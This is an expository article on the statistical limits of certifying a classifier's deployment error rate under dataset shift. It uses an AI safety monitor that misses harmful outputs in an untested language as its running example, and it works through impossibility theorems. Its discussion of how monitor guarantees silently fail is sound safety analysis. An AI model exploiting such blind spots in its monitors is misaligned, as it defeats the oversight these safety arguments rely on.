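# Limits on proving a classifier's error rate after its inputs change

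## The claim to be proved: a limit on a classifier's error in deployment

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts e-mails, a screening program sorts X-ray images, and a safety monitor sorts the outputs of an AI system into harmless and harmful. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples that people have labelled with the right class. Its developers count its errors on further labelled examples, the test set, and then deploy it on inputs that nobody has labelled. If the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same distribution, elementary statistics can be used to calculate a limit on the error rate in deployment from the error count, but often the distributions differ. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommends the name "dataset shift" for every case in which the joint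 distribution of inputs and labels changes between testing and deployment. Theorems published since 2010 show that, under unrestricted shift, no amount of labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data yields a useful limit.

### What a safety argument asserts, and on what evidence

The gap matters most to people who must vouch for a classifier in writing. A safety argument, often called a safety case, is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Many of these arguments depend on a classifier. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes an application that is built on a language model and sends every prompt and response to a safety classifier. The safety argument for that application is only as good as what one can show about the classifier.

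The argument therefore needs a claim such as "the monitor errs on at most 2% of the outputs it will meet in deployment". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a similar claim about a whole AI system, that its error rate will not drift above a level ε during deployment. The claim depends on continued training throughout deployment, which would correct for any shift as it happens. According to the sketch, this support fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm and online training is no longer an option.

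The writer of the argument usually has a fixed classifier, labelled examples from the test stage, and many unlabelled inputs from deployment or a pilot, but no labelled examples from deployment. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that true labels typically do not arrive in real time in production safety systems. A classifier's accuracy can therefore fall from 95% to 80% without producing an error signal, and a periodic offline evaluation may uncover the fall only after days or weeks.

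### Source error, target error and error limits

Write x for an input, y for its true label and h for the classifier, so that h(x) is the class that h assigns to x. The source distribution Q is the distribution that the labelled training and test examples come from, each example being a pair (x, y). The target distribution P is the distribution of the inputs, with their true labels, that the classifier meets in use. The source error and the target error of h are the probabilities that h is wrong under each:

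err_Q(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from Q

err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] when (x, y) comes from P

Nobody can observe either number directly; one can only count errors in a sample. An error limit is a number U, computed from data, that is at least the true error with a stated probability, here 95%. This probability describes the procedure. If many teams each collected their own test set and computed U in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a number no smaller than the true error, but no team could tell whether its own U was too low. For a safety argument, the procedure must reach 95% under every distribution that a reviewer cannot rule out. The claim to be proved is that err_P(h) is at most 2%, and proving it means computing a U for the target error that is also at most 2%.

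Overall error is a blunt measure for a monitor, because a monitor can err in two ways. It can pass a harmful output (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). If π is the share of outputs that are harmful, then

error = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

When π is small, the first term is close to zero even if the miss rate is high. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an overall error of 1% but misses every harmful output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a multilingual safety classifier, accordingly gives separate rates for missed harm and false alarms.

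A limit on the miss rate is also based on fewer data than a limit on the overall error, since only the harmful test examples count towards it. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test outputs were harmful and that the monitor missed 40 of them and raised 60 false alarms. Its overall error is 1%, but its miss rate is 20%, and with only 200 harmful examples the 95% limit on the miss rate is about 25%. Most of the theory is about overall error, and much of it also applies to the miss rate if Q and P are taken as distributions of harmful outputs only. But unlabelled deployment inputs then help less, because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, they reveal the distribution of all inputs, which does not determine the distribution of inputs in one class.

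### The limit when nothing shifts

Take a monitor that erred on 100 of 10,000 labelled test outputs. Each test output works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability err_Q(h), so the error count follows a binomial distribution. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, asks which error rates would make a count this low too unlikely to believe. The 95% upper limit is the rate p that solves

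Pr[at most 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, if the error rate is p] = 0.05.

If the true error rate were 2%, we would expect about 200 errors, and a count of 100 would be almost impossible. At 1.2%, we would expect 120 errors, and a count of 100 or fewer would occur in fewer than one test in twenty. The closed-form approximation in Thulin (2013), *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives 1.18%, or about 1.2%, as the rate at which that probability is one in twenty. With no shift in the inputs, the 2% claim therefore holds by a wide margin.

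With no errors in n examples, the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. About 150 error-free examples give a limit of 2%, and 10,000 give 0.03%.

The choice of formula sometimes decides whether the claim is supported. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves the exact limit and also a looser one for hand calculation, which adds √(ln(20)/2n) to the observed rate. For the monitor, the looser formula gives 2.2%, so the same 100 errors no longer support the 2% claim. The familiar normal approximation errs in the opposite direction. After a test without errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as though a finite sample had proved the classifier perfect. The exact method never falls below its stated confidence but is somewhat too cautious, a trade-off that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes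 for tests of language models. Thulin puts the extra length of a two-sided interval at about 1/n on average. That is 0.01 percentage points at 10,000 examples and half a percentage point at 200, so it matters mainly for limits on the miss rate.

Langford's theorem holds for every distribution and every classifier. He describes the procedure as a game in which a Learner tries to convince a reasonable Verifier. The Learner commits to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples, and a reviewer can check this from records. The Verifier then supplies fresh examples and counts the errors. Nobody can check from records that the examples come independently from the distribution that the limit is about, and Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the model.

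A claim about deployment requires that deployment examples come from the same distribution as test examples (P = Q). If this condition fails, the calculation still gives 1.2%, which is a correct limit on the source error but no longer a limit on the target error. Leong lists ways the condition can fail for safety classifiers, including attackers who adapt, ordinary drift in how people write, and users who switch between languages.

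### Three ways in which deployment can differ from the test

One can build a joint distribution of inputs and labels by drawing the input first and then its label, or by drawing the label first and then an input of that class. Each standard kind of shift keeps one of these steps fixed and lets another change.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the true label of each input, or its probability, does not. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a corporate mailbox before its user installs it on a personal computer. Private e-mails, which were rare in the corporate mailbox, are now common. Whether a particular e-mail is spam has not changed, but the filter may well flag harmless private messages because it learned from so few of them.

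Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same as before. In an epidemic, for example, more of the patients who come to a clinic have the disease, but they show the same symptoms as earlier patients who had it. Label shift can raise a classifier's overall error even when its error rate on each class is constant. The monitor that missed 40 of 200 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 60 of 9,800 harmless ones had an overall error of 1%. If the harmful share rises from 2% to 10% and both error rates stay the same, its overall error rises to about 2.6%.

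The labelling rule can also change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. An office that decides to treat recruiters' messages as spam has changed the right answer for e-mails that the filter used to handle correctly, though the inputs may look exactly the same. For monitors, the likely cause is a mismatch between policies. *Regime-Conditional Verification* observes that training fixes the classifier's implicit policy, which may differ from the deployer's.

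Several of these changes can happen together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider shifts that change both the input frequencies and the labelling rule "impossible to solve" at present. They also found the terminology inconsistent. Some of the definitions of covariate shift they collected keep the label probabilities fixed, while under another, covariate shift occurs precisely when those probabilities change. A reviewer who sees the term in a safety argument should ask which equation it stands for.

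### Learning a good classifier and certifying a given one

Much of the research on shift is called domain adaptation and is about learning. A method receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs and has to produce a classifier with low target error. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. A safety argument starts with a classifier already chosen and needs to certify it, that is, to compute a valid limit on its target error. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) aims for bounds on a given classifier's error that are conservative and still reasonably tight. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) also starts with a given classifier, but aims to estimate its accuracy.

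A method may find an excellent classifier even if nobody can prove that it is excellent, and it may be possible to prove a correct error limit of 40% for a poor one. A limit of 100% is always valid, so the difficulty is in proving a limit low enough to be useful. Guarantees for learning are also often relative. They state that a classifier is nearly as good as the best one in a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers under consideration, so they give no numerical limit on error until someone knows how good the best one is.

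Anyone who could compute tight limits on the target error of all classifiers in H at once could learn a good classifier by picking the one with the lowest limit. An impossibility theorem that rules out learning therefore also rules out computing tight limits for the whole class at once. It does not by itself rule out a tight limit for one particular classifier, which is what a safety argument needs.

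The literature does not always separate training a classifier to do well after a shift from proving a limit on its error. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) ask when a classifier trained on source data can be expected to perform well on target data, which could be about either. The abstract of the talk *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (VideoLectures, 2010) is clearer because it covers two separate questions. The first is what similarity between tasks gives meaningful error bounds for a predictor trained on the source, and the second is whether unlabelled target data can help to find a better predictor. The clearest formal separation is in *Relatively Smart* (2026), which does not involve shift. It pairs each learner with a certifier and calls the certifier sound only if it never underestimates the learner's error for any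 distribution in the class considered. An error limit used in a safety argument has to meet a statistical version of the same standard.

### The monitor and the missing language

The monitor with 100 errors in 10,000 test outputs now goes into service, and 5% of the outputs it checks are in a language that the test set lacked. The developers know the 5% figure because telling languages apart requires no judgement about harm. They have no labelled output in the new language. Suppose, to keep the case simple, that the other 95% come from the same distribution as the test outputs. Then

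err_P(h) = 0.95 × err_Q(h) + 0.05 × e,

where e is the monitor's error rate in the new language. The test limits err_Q(h) to 1.2%. It contains no example that bears on e.

Calling this covariate shift does not by itself limit e. The labelling rule stays the same when the inputs change, since instructions for a poison are harmful in any language. But the rule determines only the correct answers, and e also depends on how the monitor classifies outputs unlike any in its test.

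A monitor can keep working in a new language. *CREST* (2025), on a safety classifier built to transfer across languages, reports that the classifier's scores in low-resource languages absent from its training stayed close to its scores in the languages it was trained on. The researchers could make that comparison because their benchmarks had labels in those languages. HaloGuard's developers could likewise measure error rates on a benchmark of roughly 29,000 labelled prompt–output pairs in 17 languages. If another model supplies the labels, that model's error rate has to be measured too. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a safety test of two models in ten languages, the testers had a language model judge the answers and then measured how often human annotators disagreed with it.

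No such labels exist for this monitor and this language, and e could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 100%. How does the 5% affect the 1.2%?

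## Why the data alone cannot support the claim

The 5% of outputs in the new language raise the limit from 1.2% to about 6.1%, three times what the claim allows. In the worst case, the monitor errs on every output in that language, so e = 1 and the formula gives 0.95 × 1.18% + 5% = 6.1%. No calculation from the developers' data can exclude this case, even though it seems far-fetched, and the proof takes only a few lines.

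### Two worlds that produce the same data

Let A be a set of inputs with probability 0 under the source distribution and probability α under the target distribution. For the monitor, A is the set of all outputs in the new language and α is 5%. Let h be a fixed classifier, and let U be any limit on its error computed from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in the true labels of the inputs in A.

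In world 1, the true label of every input in A is the class that h assigns to it. In world 2, the true label is always a different class, so h is wrong on all of A. The two worlds are identical outside A. If r is the probability that a target example lies outside A and h gets it wrong, the target error is r in world 1 and r + α in world 2.

The labelled examples come from Q, which never produces an input in A, so the labels in A have no influence on them. The unlabelled inputs come from P and do include members of A, but they arrive without labels, and the inputs themselves are the same in both worlds. Both kinds of data therefore follow the same probability law in world 1 as in world 2, and so does U. If U is a valid 95% limit, it must reach r + α in world 2 at least 95% of the time. Hence

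Pr[U ≥ r + α] in world 1 = Pr[U ≥ r + α] in world 2 ≥ 0.95.

In world 1 the true error is only r, which may be 0, but a valid limit is still r + α or more at least 95% of the time. If the monitor's source error is exactly 1%, then r is 0.95% and the limit has to be at least 5.95%. The crude worst-case figure of 6.1% is therefore close to the best possible.

The assumption of covariate shift does not help. Both worlds satisfy it, because the inputs in A never occur in testing and so have no test labels to agree with. Without the assumption the problem is worse, because labels may also differ on inputs that the test covered. A can then be the set of all inputs, which makes α equal to 1. Since h is right about every deployment input in world 1 and wrong about every one in world 2, a valid limit has to be 100% at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the deployment inputs have exactly the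 same distribution as the test inputs. For example, the developer's and the deployer's policies may differ, and you cannot detect this from the test set and the deployment inputs.

A valid procedure has to reach its 95% in every world that the evidence leaves open, even though at most one of the two worlds is real. Whether a text in the new language contains instructions for making a poison is a fact, and anyone who reads the language could find out. But a person who reads and judges the outputs is adding evidence, namely target labels.

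The argument does not require a case as extreme as world 2, since it also works if h is wrong on only a share e of the inputs in A. The data have the same distribution whatever e is, so they are compatible with every target error between r and r + α. The 2% claim holds only if e is at most about 17.5%, since 0.95 × 1.18% + 0.05 × 17.5% comes to 2%. It is easy to imagine a monitor misjudging one output in five in a language on which nobody has tested it. Even if we assume that the monitor does no worse than a coin toss in the new language, the upper limit on the target error is 3.6%.

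### Inputs that the test could have contained but did not

The developers might reply that the new language had a very small but nonzero chance of appearing in testing. The source and target distributions would then overlap, and the argument above would not apply as it stands, because it needs a set with source probability exactly 0.

Suppose that A has a small source probability q. Under covariate shift the labels in A are now the same in testing and deployment, so the two worlds have slightly different source distributions, and in world 2 any test example from A would count as an error. As long as the test set contains no such example, however, the data are as likely in one world as in the other. Each of m test examples comes from A with probability q, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most mq. For a valid limit U it follows that, in world 1,

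Pr[U ≥ α] ≥ Pr[U ≥ α and no test example comes from A] ≥ 0.95 − mq.

The second step holds because the middle probability is the same in both worlds, and in world 2 U reaches α at least 95% of the time. If α = 5%, q is one in a million and m = 10,000, then mq = 0.01, and any valid 95% limit is at least 5% with probability at least 0.94, even if the monitor never errs.

Overlap of the supports is therefore not enough. An output in the new language is 50,000 times more likely in deployment than in testing, yet about 99 test sets in 100 contain none. The bound becomes weak only at about 3 million test examples, when the probability of missing the language has fallen to 5%. The developers could not have worked this out from their own test set. By the rule of 3/n, finding none in the new language among 10,000 test outputs shows only that q is below about 3 in 10,000, a range that easily includes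 one in a million. Ben-David and colleagues similarly note that in their learning examples, giving the uncovered points a tiny source weight does not reduce the difficulty.

A missing language at least shows up in the unlabelled deployment outputs, but Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a result that applies even when no gap is visible. They study prediction sets, which list several possible labels for an input and must contain the true one with a stated probability. They assume covariate shift and overlap, but not that the density ratio is known. Suppose that, whatever the distribution, a procedure must miss the true label on at most 5% of target inputs in at least 95% of runs. Then almost every possible label has to be in the set for at least 90% of inputs, so the sets are nearly useless. Their lemma is for continuous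 labels, and they note that a similar result holds for discrete ones.

The result also applies to error limits. Anyone with a valid limit could build a prediction set that contains only h's class when the limit is 5% or less and every class otherwise. This set would miss the true class more than 5% of the time only if the limit were too low. If valid limits were often small, valid prediction sets would often be small too, which the lemma rules out.

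A difference between test and deployment inputs can be undetectable from samples. Suppose all possible texts are split at random into two halves, and testing draws almost always from the first half and deployment almost always from the second. Long texts hardly ever repeat, so 10,000 texts from each stage would look like 20,000 texts from a single distribution. The monitor could be right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on all of the second, so a valid upper limit on its deployment error rate would have to be near 100%. (The earlier figure of 5% depended on the assumption that the other 95% of deployment outputs come from the test distribution.) Such a split is implausible, but covariate shift and overlap do not exclude it, so a safety argument that relies on only these two assumptions needs a further one, such as a known upper bound on the density ratio.

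Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) use hypothesis testing to reach a companion result in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. A prediction set that is valid under every covariate shift could be used to test whether the label depends on the stage (testing or deployment) given the input. Shah and Peters (2020) showed that, in general, no such test can do better than blind guessing. So when labels can be any real number, a valid set has infinite expected length.

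Both groups respond by settling for a weaker guarantee, that their methods approach the stated coverage as the sample grows. At a fixed sample size, the shortfall depends on how well the user has estimated unknown functions such as the density ratio, and the labelled and unlabelled data give no guaranteed bound on the estimation error. A reviewer of a safety argument should therefore treat "valid for large samples" as a weaker claim than the 95% guarantee of an exact binomial limit.

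### What more data or a better method would change

More labelled test data reduce only the sampling error. With an unlimited test set, the developers would know that the source error is exactly 1%, and the monitor's limit would fall from 6.1% to 5.95%. If the new language has a small but positive probability in the source distribution, a large enough test set will contain it, but the developers cannot know in advance how large the set must be.

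Unlabelled deployment outputs are useful for measuring α. A pilot of a few hundred gives a rough estimate of the 5%, and a million outputs give a precise one. Unlabelled outputs provide no information about e, however many are collected, because the inputs in the new language have no labels.

A better algorithm does not help either, since the proof holds however U is computed. The algorithm may use the monitor's confidence scores or internal activations, but these are the same in both worlds because the monitor and its inputs are the same. A stronger model that judges the new outputs would also return the same verdicts in both worlds. Its verdicts are evidence about e only if we assume something about its accuracy in that language.

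Randomising the procedure fails for the same reason, because its coin tosses are independent of the labels in A. However, a procedure that ignores the data and returns 100% with probability 0.95, and 0% otherwise, is a valid 95% limit. This is why the theorem gives a probability of 0.95 rather than certainty.

Proposition 2 of *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* concerns guarantees that must hold for each class separately, and it also covers randomised rules. It compares two worlds with the same target inputs. In the first, a given class occurs only in a region B, and in the second it also occurs in a region A, where the classifier's scores make it look unlikely. A rule that must catch this class in both worlds has to include it often in its prediction sets on A, and in the first world those inclusions are unnecessary. For a monitor,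 this means that if harmful outputs may or may not occur in the new language, a procedure that guarantees a low miss rate without any labels has to treat many harmless outputs there as possibly harmful.

One target label would change more. Suppose the developers pick an output in the new language at random, and a speaker of the language judges that the monitor got it right. That rules out world 2, where this could not happen. Worlds with a smaller e remain, but they no longer give the data the same probability, because a correct verdict has probability 1 − e. The 95% limit on e is now the solution of 1 − e = 0.05, so it falls from 100% to 95%. This lowers the monitor's overall limit by only a quarter of a percentage point, before any allowance for combining two limits that can each fail. If the monitor turns out to be wrong, the limit on e stays at 100%, and the developers can rule out world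 1 instead. Either way, the label is the first evidence whose probability depends on e, and each further correct verdict lowers the limit again.

### Accuracy and the labelling rule

The two-worlds argument fixes the classifier and varies the labels. Proposition 1 of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* is a related result that does not fix the classifier. It assumes that the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are known exactly, as if both samples were infinite. Under this assumption, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the target labelling rule (the probability of each label given the input) is identifiable.

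If only one labelling rule is compatible with the data, any classifier's error can be calculated by averaging over the target inputs. For two classes, 0 and 1, and two compatible rules that differ on some target inputs, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* constructs a classifier that chooses 0 wherever the first rule gives class 1 a higher probability than the second rule does, and 1 wherever the first rule gives it a lower probability. This classifier's error is strictly higher under the first rule than under the second. Since the data are the same under both rules, they cannot determine which error is the true one.

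The proposition is about what one can know for all classifiers at once. One can sometimes know a single classifier's accuracy without knowing the labelling rule. For example, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate equal to the share of harmful outputs, so a reliable figure for that share gives its error rate, even if nobody can tell which outputs are harmful. A safety argument for a particular classifier h therefore has to establish only how often h disagrees with the labelling rule, not the whole rule. But the two-worlds argument shows that, without any assumption about the shift, the data do not determine even this for any h.

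A corollary in the same paper is that no method of estimating accuracy, including the one the paper proposes, works for every kind of shift.

Statisticians who work on prediction sets describe the same situation as a missing-data problem, in which every deployment example is an input whose label is missing. Qiu and colleagues observe that the target error of a prediction set cannot be estimated without further assumptions, because the missing labels leave the joint distribution undetermined. Yang and colleagues show that covariate shift is equivalent to a standard missing-data condition, "missing at random", under which whether a label is missing does not depend on the label once the input is known. They say this condition cannot be tested without a further assumption. So the data alone can neither support the claim nor test the assumption that people most often add to support it. For example,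 when A is the set of all inputs, covariate shift can hold in one world and fail in the other while the data stay the same.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the argument in the form in which most readers will meet it. If a set has source probability 0 and positive target probability, and nothing constrains the labels there, then two target problems can agree on every source observation and require opposite predictions on the set. No learner that sees only source data can guarantee low target error on both. (Zhao writes P for the source and Q for the target, the reverse of the usage here.)

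This "support mismatch" proposition differs from the certification result in two ways that matter for a safety argument. First, it does not mention the size of the uncovered set, which determines how much harm follows. If the uncovered inputs make up 0.01% of deployment, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error, which barely affects the 2% claim. Second, it is about learning, as are the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues, which use a pair of indistinguishable labelling rules in the same way. A learner that guesses at random on A errs on half of it under either rule, so its loss is α/2. Guessing does not help a certifier, which has to allow for the full α.

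### What the result leaves open

This does not imply that classifiers usually fail after a shift. World 1, in which the monitor makes no mistakes in the new language, fits the data exactly as well as world 2. The CREST classifier held up in languages absent from its training. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reports that, on real shifts in action recognition and images, thresholds calibrated class by class on source data sometimes helped and sometimes failed. The theorem concerns what one can guarantee beforehand, so it cannot predict which will happen in a given deployment.

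A reviewer may also think some worlds are more probable than others. A reviewer who puts 90% probability on e being below 10% can combine this with the test result to calculate the probability that the 2% claim is true. This is legitimate, but the 90% comes from the reviewer's judgement or from experience with other monitors. The argument should say so, because a 95% confidence level that depends on a judgement about e is different from the one the binomial test gives.

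An assumption removes worlds from the list, and some assumptions are well grounded despite this result. Qiu and colleagues analyse data on HIV risk in South Africa, with urban and rural communities as the source and peri-urban communities as the target. Covariate shift is a plausible assumption there because the relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome appears to be similar in both groups, although HIV prevalence differs sharply between them. The monitor's developers can rely on a weaker assumption than covariate shift with full coverage. If the other 95% of outputs behave as in the test, they need a reason to believe that the monitor is wrong on no more than about 17.5% of outputs in the new language.

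## The 2010 impossibility theorems of Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál

The monitor's developers need an assumption that limits its errors on inputs the test did not cover. In 2010, researchers on domain adaptation mostly relied on three: covariate shift, a small difference between the source and target input distributions, and the existence of one classifier that does well on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift plus either one of the others does not guarantee that a learner succeeds without target labels. The proofs again compare two worlds that produce the same data, but this time both worlds satisfy assumptions that might reassure a reviewer.

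### What a learner has to achieve

The theorems concern classification with two labels, 0 and 1. A learner is any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier, so the definition covers every training method that uses only these data.

The benchmark is the best classifier in a hypothesis class H. Write err_P(H) for the lowest target error that any classifier in H achieves. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both samples,

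err_P(learner's classifier) ≤ err_P(H) + ε.

A condition on P, Q and H "suffices" if a single learner succeeds on every pair of distributions that meets the condition, for any ε and δ, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ. If a condition suffices, we can therefore say how much data the learner needs without knowing anything else about the shift. For a quantity such as the joint error, "small" means below some positive threshold, which may also depend on ε and δ.

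### The three conditions

The first condition is covariate shift in the sense used so far, without any requirement of overlap.

The second condition is a small discrepancy. Any two classifiers h and h′ in H disagree on some set of inputs, and that set may be more common under one distribution than under the other. The discrepancy is twice the largest such difference:

d = 2 × max |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

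It lies between 0 and 2. It does not depend on labels, so the developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The sample size they need depends on the complexity of H but not on the distributions.

The third condition is a small joint error λ, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Estimating λ generally requires target labels, as *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

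A 2006 theorem had already shown that a small discrepancy and a small joint error are together enough for low error on the target, even if the learner ignores the target inputs and only minimises its error on the source sample. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a learner that used the target inputs could succeed with only one of these conditions.

### Similar inputs with opposite labels

Their Example 6 shows how weak an assumption covariate shift can be. The inputs are twelve points on a line, numbered 0 to 11 in order. H contains the threshold classifiers, each of which assigns label 1 to every input below some cut-off t and label 0 to the rest. The source distribution is uniform over the odd points 1, 3, …, 11, all with label 0. The target distribution is uniform over the even points 0, 2, …, 10, all with label 1.

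Covariate shift holds because no input occurs under both distributions, so no input can have two different labels. The discrepancy is small. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between them. Odd and even points alternate, so any such run contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. The probabilities of disagreement under the two distributions therefore differ by at most 1/6, so d = 1/3.

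The joint error, however, is large. A threshold below all twelve points assigns label 0 everywhere. It is right on every source input and wrong on every target input, so the errors sum to 1. Raising it just past point 0 corrects one target input, and the sum falls to 5/6. Raising it past point 1 misclassifies a source input, and the sum returns to 1. The sum keeps alternating between 5/6 and 1 as the threshold rises, so its minimum, λ, is 5/6. A learner that finds a perfect threshold for the source data has a target error of at least 5/6, even though another threshold in H makes no target errors.

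These values differ from the printed ones. The paper spaces the points ξ = 2/23 apart and gives the discrepancy as ξ and the joint error as 1 − ξ, which would be about 0.09 and 0.91. Redko and colleagues repeat those figures. With k points on each side, the definitions give a discrepancy of 2/k and a joint error of 1 − 1/k, or 0.002 and 0.999 when k is 1,000. The paper's argument still holds, since it requires only that the discrepancy tends to 0 and the joint error to 1 as the points become denser.

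### Reweighting rescues one task and ruins another

A common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source sample. For example, if long outputs are more common in deployment than in testing, each long test output gets more weight. In 2009, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed choosing the weights that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample, then training on the weighted sample as usual. Examples 7 and 8 test this idea with thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1.

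In Example 7, with the paper's free parameter set to 0.1, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and all have label 1. The classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source data is 0.7, which errs only on the 10% of source inputs above 0.9, whereas a threshold of 1 errs on 20%. But the 0.7 threshold is wrong on every target input. Reweighting fixes this by moving nearly all the weight to the source examples above 0.9. These have label 1, so the learner chooses a threshold close to 1.

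Example 8 keeps the same source distribution and target inputs but changes the target label to 0. Plain training now classifies every target input correctly, while reweighting misclassifies nearly all of them. The table gives the errors each method approaches as the samples grow.

| | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target label | 1 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | holds | fails |
| Discrepancy | 1.8 | 1.8 |
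| Joint error | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target error after plain training | 100% | 0% |
| Target error after reweighting | 0% | 100% |

(The paper prints half this discrepancy, having left out the factor 2 of its own definition. Redko and colleagues give the target label in Example 8 as 1, but the errors they list fit only label 0.)

The learner's data have the same distribution in both examples, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help or do harm. However, a good defense of reweighting is that it assumes covariate shift, which Example 8 violates because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target.

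The proof of Theorem 1 removes this objection by combining the two constructions. Below 0.9 nothing changes. Above 0.9, a long row of alternating points replaces the continuous stretch. The source puts its 10% on the odd points, all with label 1, and the target puts all its probability on the even points, which have label 1 in world 1 and label 0 in world 2. Covariate shift now holds in both worlds, because the source never produces an even point. Reweighting still moves the weight to the odd points and learns label 1, which is right in world 1 and wrong on every target input in world 2.

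Covariate shift allows a labelling that flips between neighbouring points, even if that seems absurd. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the two samples are unlikely to share any input. If they share none, any labels on the two samples are consistent with covariate shift.

### Theorem 1: a good common rule is not enough

The theorem needs a mild condition on H. Suppose that within some set A of inputs, the regions to which the classifiers in H assign label 1 are nested, so that of any two regions one contains the other, and that there are at least three different regions. Thresholds meet this condition, as does a monitor that computes a harm score and flags everything above an adjustable cut-off. Then covariate shift plus a small joint error do not suffice. More exactly, for every η > 0 there are a source distribution Q and a distribution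 P of target inputs such that, for every learner and all sample sizes m and n, there is a labelling f of the inputs for which

1. the joint error is at most η,
2. covariate shift holds, and
3. with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

For thresholds, the proof uses the two worlds above but narrows the stretch of alternating points from 0.1 to a width w of at most η/2. In world 1, a threshold at 1 classifies the whole target correctly and misclassifies a fraction 2w of the source. In world 2, a threshold at 1 − 3w classifies the whole target correctly and misclassifies a fraction w of the source. The joint error is therefore at most η in both worlds.

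Now take any classifier that the learner might return. On each even point it is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two worlds add up to exactly 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The samples have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the learner's classifier, even if the learner tosses coins. Hence

Pr[target error ≥ 1/2 in world 1] + Pr[target error ≥ 1/2 in world 2] ≥ 1,

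and one of the two probabilities is at least 1/2. The labelling f is the one from that world.

The paper only sketches the proof and says that the extension to other classes is easy. A shorter argument covers the general case. Given three nested regions, let x₁ be an input in the middle region but not the smallest, and let x₂ be an input in the largest region but not the middle one. Let the source always produce x₁ with label 1 and the target always produce x₂. The classifier for the middle region assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, and the classifier for the largest region assigns 1 to both. Whichever label x₂ has, one classifier in H is perfect on both distributions, so λ = 0. The learner never sees a label for x₂, and the same sum of probabilities completes the proof.

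For example, suppose a monitor flags every output that scores above an adjustable cut-off. In the test, every harmless output scores 0.1 and every harmful one 0.9, but in deployment every output scores 0.6. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 both make no errors on the test. In deployment, 0.5 makes no errors if the outputs are all harmful, and 0.8 makes none if they are all harmless. In either case some cut-off works in both places, but we cannot tell from the data which one. The same holds for the missing language. Even if some classifier in the developers' class handles every language correctly, they may have deployed a different one with an equally good test record.

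Ben-David and colleagues add that the theorem extends to other classes such as half-spaces, where a flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels. It also holds under a different measure of label agreement proposed by Mansour and colleagues, because both worlds satisfy that too.

### Theorem 2: similar inputs are not enough

The companion theorem keeps the discrepancy small but allows the joint error to be large. It requires the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way, to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, any finite VC dimension is small enough. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold assigns 0 to the lower of two inputs and 1 to the higher. Under this condition, for every η > 0, there are again a Q and a P such that, for every learner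 and all m and n, there is a labelling f for which covariate shift holds, the discrepancy is at most η, and the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

The proof for thresholds uses Example 6 with at least 2/η points on each side. The odd points have label 0 in both worlds, while the even points have label 1 in world 1 and label 0 in world 2. The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 1.

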